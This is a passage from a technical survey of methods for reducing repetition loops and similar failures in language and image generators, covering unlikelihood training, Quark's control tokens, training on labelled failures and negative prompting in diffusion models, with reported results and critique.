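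DITTO's loss guards against this by penalising probabilities both above and below the target. When Xu and colleagues penalised only those above it, the model learned to give almost no probability to repeating any sentence even once. MAUVE fell from 0.77 to 0.66, but perplexity hardly changed (24.38 against 24.33), so checking perplexity alone would not have revealed the problem.

The best strength also depends on the task. A λ of 0.5 suited open-ended articles, while 0.9, a much gentler decay, suited news summaries. The researchers think this is because models repeat themselves more when they have more freedom in what to write.

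Repetition penalties applied during decoding can also cause strange errors. Xi, Pu and Mao (2022), in *Taming Repetition in Dialogue Generation*, describe a chatbot that answers a request for a hot dog with "There is no cold dog left". The penalty had lowered the score of "hot", and its opposite was the next best word. Strong penalties also made the bot more likely to give stock replies such as "I don't know". *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a 2026 study, found similar damage in a small modern model. A strong repetition penalty made one refusal end with "help with thus", and in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, the syntax broke down and the output ran to the length limit.

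Xi and colleagues therefore train two classifiers to decide when repetition is appropriate. One predicts whether the next word should repeat a word from the other person's message, and the second predicts whether it should repeat a word from the reply so far. If a classifier predicts no repetition, the program bans the earlier words for that step. Otherwise, it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

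The training data is 520,000 pairs of messages and replies from Weibo, a Chinese social network. A program can label every word in a human reply as repeated or new, so the classifiers learn from normal human repetition and need no examples of loops. Crowdworkers rated how suitable the repetition was in 100 conversations on a scale from 1 to 4. The uncontrolled bot scored 1.81, two versions with fixed penalties scored 2.38 and 2.20, the version with classifiers scored 2.61, and human replies scored 3.58. The version with classifiers still suppressed too much repetition, since its replies shared an average of 1.16 words with the other person's message, compared with 1.74 for human replies.

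The classifiers also take as input the number of words to repeat. During training, a program counts the repeated words in the human reply, and at generation time the developer sets the number. For repetition of the other person's words, settings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 produced replies that repeated an average of 0, 0.48, 1.16 and 2.04 words, respectively.

This is conditional training applied to a classifier. It worked for a relation between a reply and the conversation before it, where See and colleagues' repetition label had failed. Human replies vary in how many words they reuse, so the training data had plenty of examples with contrasting values of the number. The problem was also easier because the number described ordinary word reuse instead of severe loops, and because a ban enforced the classifier's decisions.

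Useful repetition is also difficult to measure. Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY, their decoding penalty, on prompts that call for repetition, such as song refrains and repeated labels, and it roughly halved the rate of repeated sequences. They consider this reduction moderate and therefore safe, but their measure counts loops and refrains alike, so DRY may have removed some repetition that the user wanted.

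### Repetition control in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, Chen and Wang show why many decoding penalties fail once a loop has started. A penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability that the loop's next word must reach before escape becomes impossible. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, subtracting up to 3 from that word's score raises this limit from 0.9 to 0.9945, but in a long loop the word's probability can exceed 0.9945 too.

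They propose a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of times a continuation has already occurred. Of 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and records, 150 looped until they reached the length limit under DRY, and none did when they added the new penalty to DRY. When the new penalty replaced DRY's length-based one, one output reached the limit and the loss of accuracy in mathematics seen with DRY did not occur, but lists contained fewer new items.

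In reinforcement learning, developers can put the penalty into the reward. The model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, from 2025, gives a procedure that penalises each token in a repeated sequence. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, scores the whole answer:

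repetition reward = −(1 − number of different three-token sequences / total number of three-token sequences)

An answer in which 40% of the sequences are duplicates loses 0.4, twice the maximum reward for correct formatting. Like sequence-level unlikelihood training, this penalty needs a detector and the model's current output.

*HAPO* (2025), a method for shortening the reasoning of language models, tried a similar penalty. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by roughly 5%, 8% and 9% on three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong and that three tokens was too short a sequence to count as repetition.

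Another option is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes creating the worse answer in each pair by repeating content 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The failures are artificial, as in DITTO, but each is paired with a good answer. The method reduced all three types of repetition that the developers had seen in use, whereas a presence penalty fixed only one.

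Researchers have returned to unlikelihood training itself for reasoning models. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3 models trained by learning from a copy of themselves with access to the correct solution. After this training, the smallest model reached the length limit in 7.55% of its answers to contest mathematics problems, often because it was looping.

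To collect examples of repetition, the researchers had the original model answer other problems and searched its answers for passages that appeared three times. Training with the unlikelihood loss then lowered the probability of the third occurrence when the preceding text contained the first two. The model could still write the same passage in other contexts, so this method preserves useful repetition better than penalizing every word that has already appeared.

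This cut the share of answers at the length limit to 2.92% and raised accuracy slightly, from 22.99% to 23.66%. Adding a loss that discouraged the model from stopping too early raised accuracy to 27.82%, though 4.77% of answers then reached the limit. That share fell to 3.50% when He and colleagues took the loops from a model that had already gone through the self-teaching, and to 3.26% when they had a language model pick out passages that repeated the same ideas. The loops were more useful when they resembled those the model in training would produce.

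## Quark: control tokens trained on the model's own output

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing whether a repetition label would work with enough repetitive examples. Unlikelihood training, DITTO and DIRECTOR don't test this, because they reduce repetition without a control token. Quark has a model generate text, including repetitive loops, labels that text by how repetitive it is, and trains the model on the labelled text with the ordinary loss. The label reduced repetition substantially, though less than unlikelihood training did.

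### One round, step by step

Quark (short for Quantized Reward Konditioning) needs a trained model, a set of prompts and a program that gives each output a score, or reward. For repetition, the reward is a product of three fractions:

reward = D₂ × D₃ × D₄

Here Dₙ is the number of different n-word sequences in the output divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Text that never repeats a pair of words scores 1.

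Suppose the model continues the openings of four articles, and the developer wants K = 2 groups. The program scores the outputs, sorts them by score and splits them into two equal groups. These outputs are invented, but their rewards follow from the formula, ignoring punctuation.

| Output | Reward | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The singer was born in Ohio and moved to Texas | 1.00 | 2 (best) |
| The bridge is long and the bridge is high and narrow | 0.71 | 2 (best) |
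| It was cold, it was cold and very dark | 0.64 | 1 |
| The crater is old. The crater is old. The crater is old. | 0.06 | 1 |

Each group has its own control token, which the program places in front of the prompt. The model then trains to predict each output given the token and the prompt, so it practises writing the crater loop, but only after token 1. For an output in group k, the loss is

−Σ log P(next word | token k, prompt, earlier words) + β Σ KL(original ‖ new)

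The second part penalizes the new model for moving away from the original. KL divergence measures how much the new model's next-word probabilities differ from the original's, and β sets the penalty's weight. A penalty like this is useful because a string of random words would also get a reward of 1.

The penalty also slightly discourages the change that developers want. Suppose the original model assigns 90% probability to a word that starts a repeat and 10% to a fresh word, and the new model reverses these probabilities. The divergence is 2.5 bits, which adds 0.025 bits to the loss at the β of 0.01 that Lu and colleagues used for repetition. If the fresh word is correct, the ordinary loss falls from 3.3 bits to 0.15, so the penalty has little effect here.

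In the next round, the model writes four new continuations with the best token in front of each prompt. Say they score 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The program adds them to the earlier four and sorts all eight. The best group now contains scores from 0.90 to 1.00, and the sentence about the bridge drops into group 1, although its score has not changed.

Because the program re-sorts the outputs every round, the groups stay equal in size, so the label carries as much information as K values can, which is one bit for two groups and three bits for eight. The PersonaChat repetition label may have carried almost no information.

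Repeated rounds can also take the model beyond its first set of samples, which the Decision Transformer could not do because its recordings were fixed. In an idealised version with eight groups that keeps only the newest samples, each round could make the best eighth of outputs typical. After four rounds, the model would typically write what had been the best 1 in 4,096 of its original outputs. Quark improves more slowly because it keeps the old samples, and it still needs some outputs in each round to be better than the rest.

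### The repetition experiment

Lu and colleagues started with a GPT-2 Small model fine-tuned on WikiText-103 and sorted its samples into eight groups. They generated half of the samples by greedy decoding, which often loops, and half by nucleus sampling, which rarely does. Training took 60,000 steps and about 600 hours of GPU time. They then tested the model by greedy decoding, conditioned on the token for the best group. Crowdworkers rated the continuations of 100 passages from 1 to 5.

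| Training | Duplicate two-word sequences | Duplicate three-word sequences | Perplexity | MAUVE | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 69.21% | 65.18% | 24.23 | 0.03 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.89% | 30.62% | 26.22 | 0.74 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.12% | 13.35% | 28.57 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 18.76% | 12.14% | 27.97 | 0.82 | 3.87 |
| Human text | | | | | 4.07 |

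Quark reduced duplicate two-word sequences by 42%, compared with 65% for unlikelihood training. Raters gave the two methods similar scores, with Quark at 2.75 for fluency and 3.20 for coherence, and unlikelihood training at 2.90 and 3.19. Training runs were not repeated, and raters agreed with each other only moderately, so small differences in these ratings mean little.

The gain from combining the methods is large, and raters were presumably responding to something besides reduced repetition. The combination scored 3.92 for fluency and 4.04 for coherence, and its overall rating came close to that of real Wikipedia text, but it had only about five percentage points fewer duplicate pairs than unlikelihood alone. The higher MAUVE score also suggests that the text had become more like human writing in general.

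So a control token can reduce repetition when the training data contains many examples of it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the token, because Lu and colleagues report no repetition results for a model trained on the same samples without tokens, or for the same model when given the worst group's token. Half of the samples came from nucleus sampling and contained few loops, so training on them might have helped a little even without tokens.

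Quark's repetition experiment also only partly repeats the PersonaChat experiment. GPT-2 is a transformer, unlike the PersonaChat chatbot, and the reward counted repetition within a continuation, while the chatbot mostly repeated its earlier turns. But GPT-2 still had to learn to compare each new word with the preceding text, and See and colleagues' explanation of why their relatedness label failed might have raised doubts that it could.

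### What the repeated rounds contribute

Lu and colleagues tested variants of Quark with parts removed, but only for toxicity, so the results may not carry over to repetition. They used GPT-2 Large, five groups and prompts that tend to elicit offensive text. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, supplied the reward. A prompt counted as a failure if at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

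On the test prompts, the original model failed 52.0% of the time and Quark 3.5%. The table gives results for variants on a separate set of validation prompts. Variety is the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Source of new samples | Groups used in training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of output | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model with best token | All | 3.5% | 12.72 | 0.83 |
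| Original model | All | 18.3% | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Current model with best token | Best only | 1.4% | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Current model without tokens | Best only | 14.6% | 14.19 | 0.77 |

The variant that samples only from the original model is the closest to ordinary conditional training, since the model that generates its examples never improves. It still greatly reduced toxicity, but left about five times as many failures as the full method. Sampling more often reduced toxicity further, even with the same number of training steps.

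Training on only the best group gave the lowest toxicity, so the model did not need toxic examples to learn to avoid toxicity. However, its text became less fluent and much less varied. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the small set of best outputs. If so, the other groups helped by supplying more varied text, and the tokens let the model learn from that text without imitating its toxicity.

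The last two rows compare variants trained only on the best group, and the one without a control token failed ten times as often as the one with it. This is hard to explain, because a token that precedes every training example carries no information. Lu and colleagues take the result as evidence that control tokens are useful, but some other difference between the two set-ups may be responsible.

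Because the labels are relative, a token's meaning also changes during training. Toxicity fell for all five tokens, including the worst, because the worst fifth of a better collection is less toxic. The tokens kept their order, though, so someone could still ask for the worst group. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the vectors for the bad tokens before releasing a model. This would make toxic text harder to request, but it would not remove what the model had learned from the toxic examples.

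### Is likelihood training too weak a penalty?

Arora and colleagues, who developed DIRECTOR, suspect that Quark had only moderate success in reducing repetition because it still trains with the standard likelihood loss, which makes it hard to penalise particular sequences.

The loss for a loop in the worst of eight groups is −log P(loop | prompt, token 1). Minimising this loss makes the loop more likely after token 1, but the loss doesn't include the probability of the loop after token 8. That probability falls only indirectly, because the model trains on other text after token 8 and learns to treat the tokens differently. If the model doesn't separate them well, training on loops after token 1 could even make loops more likely after token 8. Unlikelihood training avoids this problem because it directly lowers the probability of the unwanted word.

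The repetition figures fit this objection. Lu and colleagues similarly attribute the advantage of unlikelihood training to its loss, which is differentiable and captures repetition directly. The large improvement from adding it to Quark also suggests that a direct penalty can reduce repetition that the label alone does not. DIRECTOR's own results can't show whether the objection is right, because they come from a different model, dataset and measure of repetition.

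But Quark did better than unlikelihood on one measure of repetition. When the models predicted the next word of human-written articles, 25.07% of Quark's predictions were wrong repeats of an earlier word, compared with 28.57% for unlikelihood and 29.97% for ordinary training. Quark also predicted the correct word slightly more often than either. An indirect penalty can evidently change how readily a model repeats itself, even if it leaves more loops under greedy decoding.

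Greedy decoding may explain part of the remaining repetition. Suppose the best control token cuts the probability of a repeated word from 90% to 30%, and seven new words now have 10% each. With sampling, the model would repeat itself a third as often. Greedy decoding would still choose the repeated word every time, because no single alternative is more probable. Lu and colleagues don't report repetition under sampling, so it isn't clear how much of the 39.89% is due to greedy decoding.

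The toxicity results also count against the idea that labelled failures are generally a weak signal. Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that directly lowers the probability of outputs that score worse than expected. PPO failed on 4.4% of prompts, slightly more than Quark's 3.5%, and human judges chose each method's text as the less toxic equally often. The two methods may be about equally good, but if likelihood training used failures poorly, Quark should have done clearly worse.

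I think the objection is strongest for failures like repetition, where a program can identify the exact word at fault. A toxicity score applies to a whole passage, so it provides no equally precise penalty that could outperform Quark.

Direct penalties can nevertheless work very well with scores for whole answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training two models on mathematics problems only by making their wrong answers less probable. This often matched or beat PPO and GRPO, a related method that compares several answers to the same problem. Reinforcing only correct answers improved the first attempt but made answers less varied, so the models solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. The penalty moved probability to other answers the models were already fairly likely to give, without any examples of what to write instead.

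### Agents trained on labelled failures

Later researchers labelled failed attempts at tasks, which developers of AI agents often throw away. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 solve mathematics problems with a calculator, then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on the attempts. Each training prompt included a sentence asking for a correct or an incorrect solution, to match the attempt. After training, the prompt always asked for a correct one.

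Average accuracy over four sets of problems was 50.98% after training on successes alone, 54.85% with unlabelled failures added and 55.87% with labelled failures. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the failed attempts, and labelling them added about one percentage point. PPO reached 51.11% and direct preference optimisation (DPO) 49.64%, though Wang and colleagues gave both only limited resources for exploring new solutions.

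A second experiment, with 2,000 successes and 10,000 failures, shows what the label did and didn't hold back.

| Training data | Accuracy on GSM8K | Faulty calls to the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 35.63% | 3.58% |
| With unlabelled failures | 44.43% | 10.47% |
| With labelled failures | 46.93% | 7.90% |

Training on the failures improved the model's reasoning but also led it to make more faulty calculator calls. If the label had separated the two kinds of attempt perfectly, the rate of faulty calls would have stayed near 3.58%, but the label prevented only a little over a third of the increase. Training on failures with the ordinary loss can cause this kind of leakage.

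The source of the failures mattered even more than the label. With 2,000 successes, adding labelled failures from GPT-3.5 raised average accuracy by 8.74 points, but adding labelled failures from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B lowered it by 3.16. With 5,000 successes, the GPT-3.5 failures raised accuracy by 3.25 points and the LLaMA-2 failures lowered it by 6.20. A stronger model's failed attempt may contain mostly sound reasoning, so the smaller model probably learned from what GPT-3.5 did well rather than from contrasts between success and failure.

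*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) likewise argues that the quality of failures is critical, and proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Quark's repetition experiment instead gave the model examples of its own loops so that it could recognise and avoid them, and those examples didn't need to contain anything worth imitating.

### Feedback in words

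A label can also be a written comment. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct and incorrect answers, each preceded by feedback from GPT-5-nano. They then ran a loop much like Quark's. The model answered questions with positive feedback in the prompt, then trained on those answers, each labelled with the new feedback it had received.

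The model learned to use the labels. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 68.5% when prompted with positive feedback and 17.1% when prompted for an incoherent answer. The base model scored 63.8% before this training. An ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 76.2% and 77.5% regardless of the feedback requested, so the wording of a label was not enough to control accuracy without training on examples of both kinds.

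Luo and colleagues conclude that including failures did not limit the model's performance when it was asked for good answers. That seems right, but the failures brought no clear benefit in the first stage either. That stage raised accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning only on correct answers reached 30.4%. The loop then raised the labelled model's accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%, so new samples contributed much more than labels on a fixed collection. In Quark's toxicity experiments, by contrast, labelled samples from the original model had already achieved most of the reduction.

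The loop can also amplify a label's side effects. When the positive feedback included praise for concision, the model wrote shorter answers, received more of that praise and trained on those answers, so its answers kept getting shorter. Removing comments about length solved the problem. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to respond to critiques may also learn to follow incorrect ones.

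### Comparisons with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

*Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct recent comparison. It criticises Quark for using abstract tokens, which make little use of what a language model knows about words, and for teaching the model to imitate the average output in the best group. The second criticism applies mainly to methods that label fixed data, since Quark's best group improves from round to round.

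Their alternative uses a fixed collection and states a minimum score in words, for example by requesting a response with a non-toxicity score above 0.80. An output that scores 0.9 is therefore also an example for every lower threshold. The table compares methods on Qwen3-4B. Toxicity is the average score of the worst of five responses. Code efficiency is measured against reference solutions, and programs that fail score 0.

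| Method | Toxicity | Programs that passed | Code efficiency | Training time for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 | 24.5 hours |
| Quark | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 | 20.8 hours |
| Minimum scores in words, fixed data | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 | 12.4 hours |
| Control tokens, fixed data | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 | |
| Fine-tuning on the best quarter | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 | 11.6 hours |

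Quark and PPO were again nearly equal. On code, DPO and three related methods had pass rates of 67.5% to 71.0% and efficiency scores of 0.498 to 0.588, which were worse than the results for ordinary control tokens. Control tokens did not keep that advantage on Llama-3.1-8B, where they scored 0.501 for efficiency, compared with 0.507 for DPO and 0.515 for fine-tuning on the best quarter. Labels that stated minimum scores in words beat all of these on both models, so the form of the label seems to matter a good deal.

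Li and colleagues got their best results after discarding every threshold below the median score, which also removed the worst half of the examples because those outputs no longer met any threshold. Keeping those examples raised toxicity from 0.115 to 0.156 and lowered the pass rate for code from 77.7% to 74.3%. In this design, bad outputs appear only under minimums so low that good outputs meet them too. No label marks an output as bad, so the model gets little contrast from the bad examples.

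They also asked for scores above the highest threshold in training. Requests slightly above it improved the results, but requests far above it made them worse, as with the game and robot controllers.

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) combines control tokens with direct penalties. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and rates each by how its reward compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the rewards don't differ from the average and the model learns nothing. *RC-GRPO* first fine-tunes a model on successes and failures, each marked with a high-reward or low-reward token, then uses both tokens during GRPO so that each group is more likely to contain both successes and failures.

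They tested this on tasks that require several rounds of tool calls. The first row of the table shows the usual procedure, fine-tuning on successes and then GRPO.

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Tokens used during GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | No | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | Yes | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | No | 73.75% | 46.25% |
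| Labelled successes and failures | Yes | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Control tokens didn't help when the model first saw them during GRPO, as one would expect of labels it had never learned. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, using the tokens raised Qwen's score by 11.25 points but LLaMA's by only 2.5. All the overall scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 tasks, so LLaMA's gain is probably two tasks.

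The larger improvement came from fine-tuning, where Zhong and colleagues added the failures and the tokens together. They did not train a model on the same failures without tokens. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in their own experiments and found that the failed attempts themselves accounted for most of their gain.

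## Labelling an image generator's own defects as "Weird image"

Image generators have a failure similar to the repetition loop. They draw people with tangled limbs, extra arms and distorted faces, which photographs almost never show. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, trained a detector for these defects. It marked an average of 8.46 defects per image in pictures of people by SDXL, an open image generator, and 0.11 in real portraits. Portraits show fewer limbs than full scenes, which exaggerates the gap, but even so, developers can't collect many examples of this failure from photographs.

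Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, took their examples from generated images instead. They put "Weird image." before the captions of bad images, trained the generator Stable Diffusion on these examples, and then steered it away from that phrase. This is the image counterpart of Quark, but with one round of training instead of many.

### Steering away from a prompt

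Stable Diffusion and SDXL are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned image, and a neural network predicts that noise from the noisy image and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, for example over 50 steps.

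Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, added a way to strengthen the effect of the prompt. During training, the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without a caption. During generation, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × ε(x, prompt) − w × ε(x, empty prompt)

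Here x is the noisy image, ε is the predicted noise, and w sets the guidance strength. A higher w makes images more typical of the prompt but less varied.

A negative prompt is a description of what the user doesn't want, and it takes the place of the empty prompt. Rearranging the formula shows what it does:

guided prediction = ε(x, prompt) + w × [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, negative prompt)]

The program pushes the image along the difference between the two predictions. In terms of probability, this multiplies the usual P(image | prompt) by [P(image | prompt) / P(image | negative prompt)]^w, so it favours images that are likely under the prompt and unlikely under the negative prompt.

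As an invented example, suppose w is 2 and the network predicts noise of 0.5 at some pixel when given the main prompt. The push then depends on what the network has learned about the negative prompt.

| What the network has learned | Prediction for the negative prompt | Push | Guided prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It describes distorted images | 0.2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it works like an empty prompt | 0.4 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 |
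| No difference from the main prompt | 0.5 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row the push is zero, so raising w has no effect. The middle row is more realistic for a label the network has never seen. The image still gets the ordinary push from an empty prompt, but the label adds nothing.

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a real case in which developers trained models to ignore phrases that ask for nudity, and those phrases then stopped working as negative prompts. To steer the models away from nudity, the researchers had to replace the phrases with vectors that could still make the models generate it.

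"Weird image" is ordinary English, so Stable Diffusion may have linked it to something, perhaps surreal art, before Wu and colleagues' training. But the phrase probably wasn't much use for avoiding bad limbs. The instructions for writing negative prompts in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) warn that vague terms like "bad" do little.

Telling an image generator in the main prompt to leave something out works badly. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested adding "without" and the name of the unwanted thing. This scored 3.88 on a measure of how well the generator suppressed the unwanted thing, compared with 14.38 for the unchanged prompt and 86.88 for a new form of negative guidance. Sometimes the added words made the unwanted thing appear in a picture that had lacked it.

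Negative prompts can backfire too. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* that a negative prompt takes effect only after the main prompt has begun to produce the unwanted content, which it removes by cancelling the main prompt's contribution. If the negative prompt pulls toward that content more strongly than the main prompt does, the subtraction can create it instead, according to a summary of their work in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025).

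### From users' choices to a label

Wu and colleagues began with the chat history of a public Discord server where people typed prompts to a Stable Diffusion bot. The bot returned several images, and the user sent a favourite back for refinement. From this history, they collected 98,807 images generated from 25,205 prompts. Each prompt had one preferred image, chosen by one of 2,659 users.

They trained a preference classifier on these choices by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to score the chosen image higher than the others. On 5,000 prompts kept for testing, it picked the user's favourite 43.5% of the time. The original CLIP did so about 33% of the time and human participants on the same task 42.0%, while random guessing would have been right 26.1% of the time.

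The Discord images only trained the classifier. For the generator, Wu and colleagues scored images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of generated images and their prompts. They took the highest-scoring image for each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as non-preferred, but only if it stood out. An image's share of its group was

share = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all images with the same prompt

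For the non-preferred images, they reversed the sign of every score. In a group of n images, an image's share had to exceed 2/n. With four images, the share had to exceed half, so an image had to score at least 1.1 points above the other three if those had equal scores. No image in a group of two could qualify, because its share would have had to exceed 1.

The final training set had 37,572 preferred images, 21,108 non-preferred ones, and 200,231 real images to keep the model from drifting. Only the non-preferred images, about one-twelfth of the set, got the prefix "Weird image.", so the model had plenty of unlabelled images to contrast them with.

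However, the label was noisy. It marked the image that the classifier rated worst for its prompt, but that image might have been dull or off-topic instead of distorted. The preferred images could also contain bad hands, as long as the alternatives were worse.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. They trained for 10,000 steps of 40 images each, about one and a half passes through the data. When generating images, they used only "Weird image." as the negative prompt.

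The user study covered 100 prompts. For each prompt, the original and adapted models each generated an image from the same noise, and five people chose the one that better matched the prompt's intention. The adapted model won the majority of votes for 72% of prompts and the original for 28%. Adaptation helped most when the original image had obvious defects, and hardly improved images that were already good.

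### Was the problem missing "awareness"?

Wu and colleagues argue that bad images are "a problem of missing 'awareness' rather than model capacity". In their view, Stable Diffusion could already draw people better than it did, but it hadn't learned to distinguish images people like from images they don't.

The experiment gives this some support. LoRA's corrections merge into the existing weights, so the adapted model was no larger than the original, yet a short period of training improved its images. The original network must therefore have been large enough to produce those better images.

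But the user study doesn't show that the label was responsible. The adapted model had also trained on tens of thousands of preferred images and on real images selected for their looks. Wu and colleagues trained a comparison model on the real images alone, for the same number of steps, and show a few pictures in which it still draws unnatural limbs. They report no votes or defect counts for that model, and no results for a model trained only on the preferred images, the adapted model without its negative prompt, or the original model with "Weird image." as its negative prompt.

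Wang, Zhang and Zhang ran the last of these comparisons in a later version of the experiment. They trained their detector on 37,554 generated images in which people had marked the defects. They then used it to find defects in new SDXL images and added labels to those images' captions, such as "weird" followed by the type of defect. After fine-tuning SDXL on these images, they gave the labels as negative prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

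Fifteen people compared 200 pairs of images for defects in the human figures. They judged the fine-tuned model's image better than the original model's in 55% of cases, about the same in 6.3% and worse in 38.7%. Both models used the same negative prompts, so the advantage must have come from the fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and Zhang didn't train a model on the same images without labels, so the label's own contribution is unknown.

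This advantage looks much smaller than Wu and colleagues' 72% to 28%, partly because they counted majorities instead of individual votes. The fine-tuned SDXL won 59% of individual comparisons, excluding ties. If five independent voters each favoured it at that rate, it would win the majority 66% of the time. The studies also used different generators and asked different questions.

The detector also had few examples of some defects, because generators draw them rarely, even across 37,554 images. It scored 74.5 out of 100 at finding distorted hands, which appeared 4,875 times in its validation images, but zero at finding missing hands, which appeared on only two people. Fine-tuning can't attach a reliable label to a defect that the detector misses.

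### Learning the negative prompt

If a generator can already draw better images, a better negative prompt might be enough to get them without changing the generator. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *ReNeg*. A text encoder turns any prompt into a set of vectors, called an embedding, before the generator uses it. The researchers froze all the generator's weights and adjusted only the negative prompt's embedding, starting from the embedding of an empty prompt.

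At each training step, the generator starts an image from one of 10,000 prompts, using the current negative embedding. Near the end of generation, the program directly estimates the finished image. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the estimate, and the program uses the gradient of the score to update the embedding. After 4,000 steps, the embedding works as a general negative prompt, and ten more steps can adapt it to a particular main prompt.

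ReNeg trains on the model's own output, without labelled examples of failures. Its information about what is bad comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between images. The table shows average scores on three automatic quality measures for 1,632 test prompts.

| Negative prompt | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.67 | 18.40 | 5.23 |
| Handwritten list of defects | 26.79 | 19.14 | 5.26 |
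| Learned, the same for every prompt | 29.16 | 19.90 | 5.45 |
| Learned, adapted to each prompt | 29.84 | 19.97 | 5.50 |

HPSv2.1 is also the reward model used to train the embedding, so the large gain in the first column comes partly from optimising for that same metric. On PickScore, a fairer measure, the general learned embedding improved on the handwritten list by about as much as the list improved on having no negative prompt.

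The handwritten list helped even though it required no examples of failures. Stable Diffusion had evidently learned something about words like "distorted" and "low resolution" from its training captions, even if those captions didn't describe the generator's own mistakes.

The learned embedding works in other generators that share the same text encoder, including some that make videos. In the video generator ZeroScope, it raised an aesthetic score from 49.9 to 58.7 but made motion slightly less smooth. A handwritten prompt scored 53.1.

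ReNeg is better evidence than the "Weird image" experiment that the network could already produce more pleasing images, because ReNeg changed none of the network's weights. But those images may not be more anatomically correct. When Li, Liu and colleagues used the learned embedding as a main prompt, they got muted colours and no clear content rather than mangled hands. They didn't count defects, so the higher scores may mostly reflect better colour and detail.

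### A second model trained on what people dislike

A single embedding may be too small to represent everything that can go wrong in an image. *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model, with separate weights, to make the negative prediction. Preference training normally uses pairs of generated images and makes the one that people chose more likely. Diffusion-NPO uses existing preference data but swaps the images in every pair, so the second model learns to produce what people rejected. For methods that use a reward R between 0 and 1, it replaces R with 1 − R.

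The negative model must not become too different from the main one. Its predictions should match the main model's for most of the image and differ on the flaws. If the two models' predictions were independent random noise with a variance of 1, the guided prediction would have a variance of 2w² + 2w + 1, which is 98.5 at Stable Diffusion's usual guidance setting of 7.5 (w = 6.5). The researchers therefore mix some of the main model's preference training back into the negative model. When the two models differed too little, the method had no effect, and when they differed too much, images became blurred or unnatural.

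Running ordinary preference training for longer did not match the gain from adding a negative partner. A model with 2,000 steps of ordinary training, paired with a negative partner also trained for 2,000 steps, scored 21.47 on PickScore. A model with ten times as much ordinary training and no partner scored 21.05. Both approaches used the same kind of image pairs, and ordinary preference training also learns from the rejected image in each pair, so the advantage came from using the failures in the negative prediction, not just from having them in the data.

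Artificial failures worked about as well as natural ones. Applying mild damage such as blur to the rejected images raised PickScore from 21.58 to 21.60, a negligible change. Pairing images with the wrong captions lowered the score slightly, to 21.55. In a user study with 750 votes, Diffusion-NPO's clearest benefits were in fine detail, colour and lighting. Wang, Shui and colleagues say it improved composition "to some extent", so it may do less for misplaced limbs than for texture.

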